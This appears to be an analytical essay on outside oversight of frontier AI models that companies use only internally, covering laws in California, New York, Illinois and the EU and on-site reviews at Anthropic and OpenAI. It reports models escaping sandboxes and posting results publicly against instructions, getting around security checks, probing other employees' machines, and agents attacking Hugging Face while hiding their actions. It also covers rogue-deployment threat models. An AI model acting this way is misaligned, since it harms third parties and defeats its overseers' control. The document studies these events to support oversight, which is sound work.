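If the pilot included Mythos Preview, as seems likely, the model was without a known outside evaluator for at most 20 of the 42 days (48%). If it did not, the gap could have lasted up to 35 days (83%). METR may also have received the model on the first day. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the date each evaluator got access, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

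The calculation doesn't account for the outside pilot users who also received early versions from Anthropic. Anthropic gave no dates for this either, so these users may have seen the model before the evaluators did. The calculation also counts from 24 February, although METR argues that some of the danger, such as theft of the weights, begins during training. And a snapshot sent to an evaluator may not match the version staff were using at the time, which matters because the severe incidents involved early versions.

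Most of the testers could study Mythos Preview's abilities but could not learn what it was doing inside Anthropic. METR's pilot was an exception, because METR received non-public information about how the four companies used and monitored AI internally and how fast their research was moving, as well as the models and their raw chains of thought. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one that would survive a serious attempt to shut it down.

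METR scheduled the pilot independently of model launches, so it could see a company's models even when no release was planned. METR called the access unprecedented in its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on the terms of METR's work at release time. But they could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, and they could also remove any non-public detail about themselves. METR noted a removal only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

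Four rival companies accepted these terms, which suggests that outsiders can examine unreleased models without leaks that the companies would find unacceptable. But METR tentatively planned its next round for late 2026, so a company could start using a model in April and replace it by autumn without any round covering it.

Published reviews lagged as well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and METR notes that its findings cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time of that review, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for at least two months. Anthropic's later risk report covered Mythos Preview, but with passages redacted. Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

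Reviewers would need such access to judge Anthropic's most important claims about Mythos Preview. The model's abilities had risen faster than the previous trend, and Anthropic attributes the jump to human research rather than help from earlier AI models. Anthropic says this is its most direct evidence that AI was not yet driving a rapid acceleration, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave external reviewers more detail than it gave the public.

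### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. On 20 July, in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company disclosed that it had at one point withdrawn its own staff's access to the model.

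According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group had been using a model under monitoring when it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published results on a public website although staff had told it to report them only inside the company. In another, it worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt, and said so in its comments and its reasoning.

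OpenAI traced the problem to its safeguards, which judged one action at a time. A long-running model can reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, can pause it and alerts the user, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

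OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards for several weeks.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. There were few situations, and OpenAI had already used observed failures to design the tests and improve the model, so one would expect the model to do well on similar cases. OpenAI also decided itself which failures were minor. Its list of low-severity cases includes one in which the model, without good reason, explored other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might have classified that case differently, or might have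 agreed with OpenAI after seeing the full record.

OpenAI names no outside evaluator that took part when it allowed the model to be used, paused it, tested the new safeguards or restored access. The most capable internal models, which OpenAI gave METR in February and March, may have included this one, but neither organisation has confirmed this. OpenAI also does not give the dates on which internal use began, stopped and resumed, so outsiders cannot work out how long the model ran under the inadequate safeguards or how long the public waited to hear about them.

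Some outsiders did come across the model's work by accident. It had published results on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but several participants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries. When the company Prime Intellect tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the contest, Opus 4.7 also built on the method and credited it. None of these people could have known from the results alone that OpenAI's model had evaded its restrictions to post them.

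The press could add little to the company's account. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) carefully summarized that account two days after it appeared, but had no independent source to compare it with.

OpenAI concludes that tests before deployment can never match real use, and that a company should start with a small group, watch closely and be ready to stop. The Mythos Preview case supports this view, since its serious incidents also came to light through monitored use after testing had ended. This is a reasonable argument for gradual internal deployment, but it also weakens any proposal that relies only on outside tests before staff get a model, because outside testers would miss many of the same failures. If monitoring catches what tests cannot, evaluators need to know whether the monitoring works. Neither company has described having outsiders check this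 before it restored or widened access.

### Models with no planned release

Mythos Preview eventually got a system card and an announcement. Other models do much of the same work inside a company without either. Anthropic described two such models in an August 2026 risk report covering its models as a group. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

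Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding and agentic work and have noticed an improvement on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them. This is an ordinary commercial explanation, and nothing suggests that the company withheld the model to avoid outside tests. Even so, customers and independent researchers cannot examine a model that Anthropic's employees can use and that is stronger than anything the company sells.

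The public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic issues risk reports on a schedule. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the reports come out every three to six months and that the August edition is 186 pages long. In that edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers could learn from it that a stronger model existed, but only months late if the model had come into use just after the previous edition.

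Withholding a model for safety reasons could keep it from outside scrutiny in the same way. If internal tests showed a new model exceeding its permissions, its developer might cancel the launch but keep the model for its own use. Cancelling would be responsible and would protect customers. But without a launch date, evaluators could no longer expect to receive a final checkpoint, and the public could no longer expect a system card. Outsiders would particularly want to examine such a model before the developer's staff started using it.

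The public can also know much more about an internal model's output than about the model. OpenAI announced the disproof of the Erdős conjecture about two months before it described the unwanted behaviour of the model that produced it. Mathematicians can verify the proof without using the model, but this does not tell them what access the model had while writing it, whether the model tried to exceed that access, or what else OpenAI's staff use the model for.

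## What laws and agreements require about internal use

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report that it issues on its own schedule. Since September 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have required some reporting about internal models. Whether the European Union's AI Act does the same is unsettled. These laws mostly require a company to describe its models and how it manages their risks. They rarely give anyone outside the company a right to examine a model.

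### California: summaries that only the state reads

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that covers the risks it assessed and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company does not have to publish this report for a model that only its own staff use.

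Other duties apply whether or not outsiders can use the model. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it handles internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company decides what commitments to make in the framework, but it must follow them once they are published. If it committed to a review before staff could use a new model, like the one Anthropic carried out for Mythos Preview, skipping the review would break the law.

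A large developer must also send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

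This duty only requires the company to summarise the assessments it has made, and the law sets no minimum for what an assessment must contain. Because summaries are due every three months, a model could also be used internally and announced before one is due. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. If a model came into use at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that a summary would fall due within its first 42 days would be 46%.

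The summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read them, and the state's public records law does not apply. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law does not require the report to include anything from the summaries, so the public may learn nothing from them, even in aggregate.

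An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments of internal models. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". In documents that companies must publish, such as the frameworks, the law also lets them redact trade secrets. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years.

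Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days and say whether it involved internal use. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident without such harm can still qualify if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The early versions of Mythos Preview that tried to conceal their actions may or may not have met this standard. The developer judges this first, so the state may never hear of a case that the developer considers too minor.

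SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so it probably would not cover an outside evaluator working at the company. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The earlier version allowed up to $10 million. SB 53 does not let the state examine a model, and although a lawsuit could force a company to produce documents, the Attorney General would first need a reason to sue.

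### New York: a register and a regulator with more discretion

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its wording closely follows that of California's law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). As in California, large developers must publish a framework and send the state regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. In New York, the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

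New York's office has somewhat more control than Cal OES. A developer in California can choose any reasonable reporting schedule and inform the state, whereas in New York a schedule other than every three months must be "agreed upon by the office". The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, while California's corresponding provision covers only incident reports and reports from employees. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

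Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration at least every two years. They give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office publishes a list of the developers. The register shows which companies the law covers, but not which models they have. A company could register and then train several internal models without updating its entry, unless the office required more.

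The office may write rules that add "reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to ask for a list of models in internal use, with the date staff began using each one. The list would reveal little about how the models work, and it would provide information whose absence made it impossible to date outsiders' first access to Mythos Preview. As the Act stands, though, New York has no more right than California to test a model.

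The Act also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company with engineers in New York would find it hard to avoid the Act, but one that trained a model elsewhere and kept it off its New York systems might be able to.

### Illinois: an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require this.

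According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework that a large developer publishes under the Illinois Act must address risks from internal use. The Act also regulates auditors' access and how their results are reported, retained and published. According to a summary on BillTrack50, large developers must also submit periodic summaries about internal use, as in California and New York.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date, but Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers had moved the date from 2027 to 2028. The most likely explanation seems to be that the Act applies from 2027 and audits begin in 2028, which is consistent with both accounts.

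An audit addresses the main weakness of the California and New York laws, which is that nobody outside the company checks what it reports. If a framework requires tests before staff use a new model extensively, an auditor could ask for the test records and compare their dates with the date when use began. Daniel Didech, a state representative, defended the audit requirement by arguing that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

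But a compliance audit differs from an evaluation of a model because it can establish that a company ran the tests it promised without establishing that those tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability. The company also hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, as it does in financial auditing. Rewind 93.5 reports that Anthropic was among those whose concerns led lawmakers to clarify auditors' qualifications, what the audit must contain and how proprietary information is protected. The value of the audits will depend heavily on those details. An annual audit will also examine some models long after staff have replaced them.

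### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act never expressly mentions internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) examines the provisions that could include or exclude it. He concludes that the Act covers most internal use, but calls the question open. He also co-wrote Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which called attention to the risks of internal deployment.

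The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to providers that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gave staff in its Dublin office an internal coding agent would seem to qualify. The Act also covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, and foreign companies when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". On that reading, an agent that ran only in California could fall under the Act if the company sent its research results to colleagues in Europe.

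It is harder to show that the EU AI Act covers internal use of general-purpose models, which are subject to the duties that matter most for frontier companies. Article 2 covers providers that place these models "on the market" and doesn't mention putting a model into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that it has no obligations for an internal model because the model has never been on any market.

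One reply is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it in terms of supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and under another EU regulation that phrase includes use in a company's own business. The European Commission's guidelines on these models also give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning and leaves almost no difference between the two terms.

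Pistillo prefers an argument from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, so almost every important internal model would be part of such a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly regulate companies' internal use of weaker, specialised AI but not of their most capable models.

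The companies' best argument is probably also in Recital 97, which states that obligations for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying others with a product or service, provided that people's rights are unaffected. How far this helps a company depends on what the model does there, so the exemption weakens as companies automate more of their work. Anthropic, for example, could hardly argue that a model that wrote much of its product code was inessential to its products. It would have a better case for an exploratory model that a few researchers used for experiments.

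Companies could also rely on the Act's exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. Under this test, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the training of the company's next product would not.

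The comparison with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The chemicals rule caps scientific research at one tonne of a substance a year. That cap has no obvious equivalent for software, and some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed that description might exempt much more of what AI companies do.

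Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system enters service or a model reaches the market. Pistillo argues that internal use puts a system into service and so ends the exclusion. Even if he is right, his argument would not bring a model still in training under the Act, although METR's concern about stolen weights already applies at that stage.

### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

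The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report must also describe the versions that the company sells or uses, and how their safeguards differ. A company that gave its researchers a helpful-only version would have to include that version in the report.

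The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Kwon and Casper note that a company owes a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which the Code defines as a "high-level description", along with reports of serious incidents. But the Act's scope is disputed, and Kwon and Casper also accept the argument from Recital 97 that most internal models would count as being on the market. If that argument holds, companies would also owe regulators a full Model Report, with a detailed account of each of those models.

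The EU rules also go beyond reporting. Appendix 3.5 of the Code calls for evaluations by independent outsiders, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model in certain cases and request access to the model, including its source code. These are the strongest rights to examine a model in any of the laws discussed here, but they too apply only to models within the Act's scope.

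### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper published their study in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They identify weaknesses in the rules' scope and timing and in what regulators can verify. They examine the European and state rules and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

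The laws of California and New York require frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could mean the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company relies on the results. A company could describe a model as experimental while hundreds of engineers used it every day. The federal bill would require developers to take part in government evaluations, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would therefore have little effect on a company that never released its model.

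Timing is a problem because an internal model can change every day. Public models come in distinct versions because customers need a stable product, but a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to more tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require an update under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code handles this better than a fixed schedule would, because it requires a new report when a model's abilities change materially, for instance through "access to additional tools", but the company decides whether a change is material.

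This criticism is fair, though a regulator could not realistically review every change. Researchers routinely make adjustments every day, and having to report each one would create a lot of paperwork and little insight. A rule could instead refer to events that are easy to identify, such as when staff outside the original team first get access to a model, or when a model is first allowed to launch training runs.

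Regulators cannot independently verify what companies tell them, and this is the hardest weakness to repair. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But both excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and they would need other evidence to discover a false one. Incident reports cover failures but not normal use.

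The federal bill would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first need to know which companies to ask, and they may have no sign that a purely internal system exists. This is less of a problem with companies as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic than with a new company that trains a powerful model without selling anything. New York's register would help with such a company only if it had enough revenue to count as large, and without customers it might not.

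In other dangerous industries, governments examine the activity itself. Kwon and Casper cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration, which receives detailed trial protocols before a drug is tested on people. Kwon and Casper accept that AI companies have legitimate secrets. These examples show that regulators can inspect companies and still keep their information confidential, although building the necessary expertise and secure facilities would take time.

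For now, the deepest outside access depends on contracts. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR and OpenAI's November arrangements with four outside assessors give outsiders more access to the companies than any of the state laws require. The table shows what each law or agreement requires a company to report and, separately, what it allows an outsider to inspect.

| Instrument | Does it reach a model used only internally? | Duty to report | Who receives the report | Right to inspect the model |
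|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Framework; summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Public for the framework; Cal OES, in confidence, for the rest | None |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration of the company | Public for the framework; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the rest | None |
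| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Framework; periodic summaries on internal use; incidents | Public for the framework; state authorities for incidents | Independent auditors check the company's compliance every year, probably from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | Model Report, including use in developing other models; serious incidents | AI Office | Commission may evaluate models within the Act's scope; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
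| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill | Arguably, but with no effective sanction before release | Code, training data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Yes, through the materials it can demand |
| Testing agreements with the American and British institutes | Unclear | No statutory duty | The institutes | Only with the company's consent |

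## The first on-site reviews: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

None of the American state laws gives outsiders a right to test a model inside a company, so those who have worked there were invited. The first such visits took place in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe two of them in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In what they call an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Their account is sympathetic, since they want companies to host many more of these reviews and they thank David Rein, the METR researcher who carried out the first one, for his comments. But they are frank about how limited both reviews were.

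### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR reports that a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the first review, separately from the assessment of four companies that METR was running in February and March. METR tested the companies' internal models remotely for that assessment. For the Anthropic review, Rein worked on site for three weeks, testing part of the live system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

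The pilot covered most of what Charnock and colleagues would want to know about whether the monitors see the agents' activity and recognise harmful behaviour. METR's published account does not mention testing the next stage, in which someone must read an alert in time to prevent harm. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours.

METR gave Anthropic its full findings, then published an account without some of the sensitive details. METR's index of its posts dates the account to 26 March. Charnock and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic had to approve the account, but they note that METR describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem. METR planned a follow-up only tentatively, and Anthropic did not give METR lasting access until their agreement in October.

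### Six days at OpenAI

The second review followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack without their usual safety restrictions. Three models took part, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, and OpenAI had released only one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol.

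Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then asked METR to assess how the models had behaved. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined the investigation.

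A New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI invited three researchers to its San Francisco offices for two days, starting on 29 July, and asked them back twice to deal with unanswered questions, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in the offices, and OpenAI limited the investigation to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two-month incident.

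On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published its views on what such an investigation requires. Charnock and colleagues, citing that post and a similar proposal, say investigators need transcripts of the agents' actions, intermediate checkpoints, the environments in which the agents operated, and enough computing power. OpenAI provided transcripts, but the researchers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

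Even so, they had far more material than they could read. It included roughly 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. If all three researchers had read only the message board for 14 hours a day over six days, they would have had about three quarters of a second for each entry. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in API credits.

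The researchers cautioned readers about that analysis, writing that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the Times that the AI analysts were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. The analysts were similar to the models that had carried out the attack, so they may have had some of the same blind spots. Conclusions that a researcher checked against the transcripts deserve more confidence than those that rest on the AI agents' summaries.

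The researchers concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack, partly in secret, and that a main motive was to understand how the test was scoring them.

METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, but the researchers were able to explain what access they had lacked and how much the redactions mattered. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had supported publication and that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry".

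OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to more of its training and testing, and published a plan to strengthen its security and incident response. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the outside review, because OpenAI was also conducting its own investigation. Anthropic's quick fix in March is easier to credit to the evaluator, who reported a fault the company had not known about.

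### A parallel review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. They published their account on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended and too late for the GovAI paper to cover it. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, accompanied them on site, and issued them devices that stayed on the premises.

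They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

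Of the two reviews at OpenAI, the one with deeper access to the company's systems produced the less detailed public account. Security is a plausible reason, because a detailed description of live defences could help an attacker, whereas the Hugging Face breach was already public. But readers cannot judge whether the redactions served that purpose if the evaluators are not allowed to describe them.

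### What evaluators learned on site

METR's work with Anthropic allows a fairly direct comparison of remote and on-site review. Around the time Rein was working in Anthropic's offices, METR sent the company a detailed questionnaire for its four-company assessment. Anthropic could answer only with what it knew, and it did not know about the vulnerabilities Rein found. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model through an API would not have revealed it, because the fault lay in the system around the model.

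A company could instead build a copy of its monitoring system and let outsiders attack the copy remotely. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the real system. Companies also change their internal systems constantly, so keeping a copy accurate might take more work than hosting an evaluator.

The benefit of being on site is less clear for the Hugging Face investigation, because the researchers spent much of their time on transcripts, which OpenAI could in principle have sent them. Working in the building probably made it easier to follow up, as when they asked how OpenAI had constructed the data sets and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told the Times that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They learned how complex the agents' organisation was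 only on the last day, and would have missed it if OpenAI had held them to the original two days. Even six days may not have been enough, since their understanding was still changing when the visits ended.

In one respect, the researchers in OpenAI's offices had less access than METR had remotely in June. METR (2026) could send its own requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the Hugging Face investigation the researchers could only study records of what the agents had already done.

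This limited what they could conclude about causes. According to the Times, the agents wrongly believed that the test would fail them for cheating. An investigator who could run the model again might remove that belief and see whether the agents still tried to hide their actions. Without the model, the researchers could read the agents' written reasons but could not test whether those reasons explained the behaviour.

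### The limits of a small pilot

All three reviews were small. Assuming five-day weeks, they took at most 65 person-days on site: 15 at Anthropic, 18 for the Hugging Face investigation and 32 for the review of OpenAI's monitoring. The total excludes the evaluators' further work on analysis and writing.

A pilot of this size can show that a system has faults, but it gives little idea of how many remain. Software testers sometimes estimate this by having two people search separately and comparing their results. If each finds ten faults and five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20, of which the two have found 15. The estimate is usually too low, because both searchers tend to find the easy faults. Rein worked alone, so this method could not be used at Anthropic.

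The results also go out of date. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the summer review, so the evaluators assessed it as it stood on and before 21 July. When they published their summary, that version was three months old. Charnock and colleagues think periodic reviews may be insufficient for this reason, and that companies should already be hosting evaluators continuously.

Reviews by invitation are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission a review when they expect favourable results. Anthropic invited an evaluator to look for faults, but a company with much weaker monitoring might never do so. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Charnock and colleagues mention no outside on-site investigation in either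 case.

### The limits of an investigation after the event

An investigation that begins with a known breach cannot show how often similar breaches go unnoticed. The Hugging Face attack was discovered because the victim detected it. If agents did damage only inside their developer's own systems, there would be no outside victim to report it, and the developer might not notice. To estimate how common such cases are, evaluators would need to sample ordinary agent activity, including activity from weeks when nobody reported a problem.

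OpenAI's terms narrowed the investigation further. The Times reported that the agents had also gained access to a computer cluster inside OpenAI and obtained credentials that exposed some of its internal data. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, which took part in the investigation, said that it had examined only a fraction of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was repairing the damage.

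OpenAI's report covered the full two months, but in less depth than METR and Redwood covered their single week. For the rest of that period, including what the agents did inside OpenAI, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

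## Anthropic's agreement with METR, October 2026

METR and Redwood had six days to study one week of an incident that lasted two months. In September 2026, a few weeks after they published their report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting evaluators work inside AI companies permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" and named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

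Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic and other companies had had similar, less severe incidents, so he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

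Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Embedded evaluators matter to this plan because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company is keeping its promise. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. He expected legislation to take time and thought that voluntary standards would work better if evaluators could verify compliance. Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei asked governments to hold the other frontier companies to the same standard.

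Accenture, the consulting firm, was the first partner Anthropic announced. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

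### Three tiers of access

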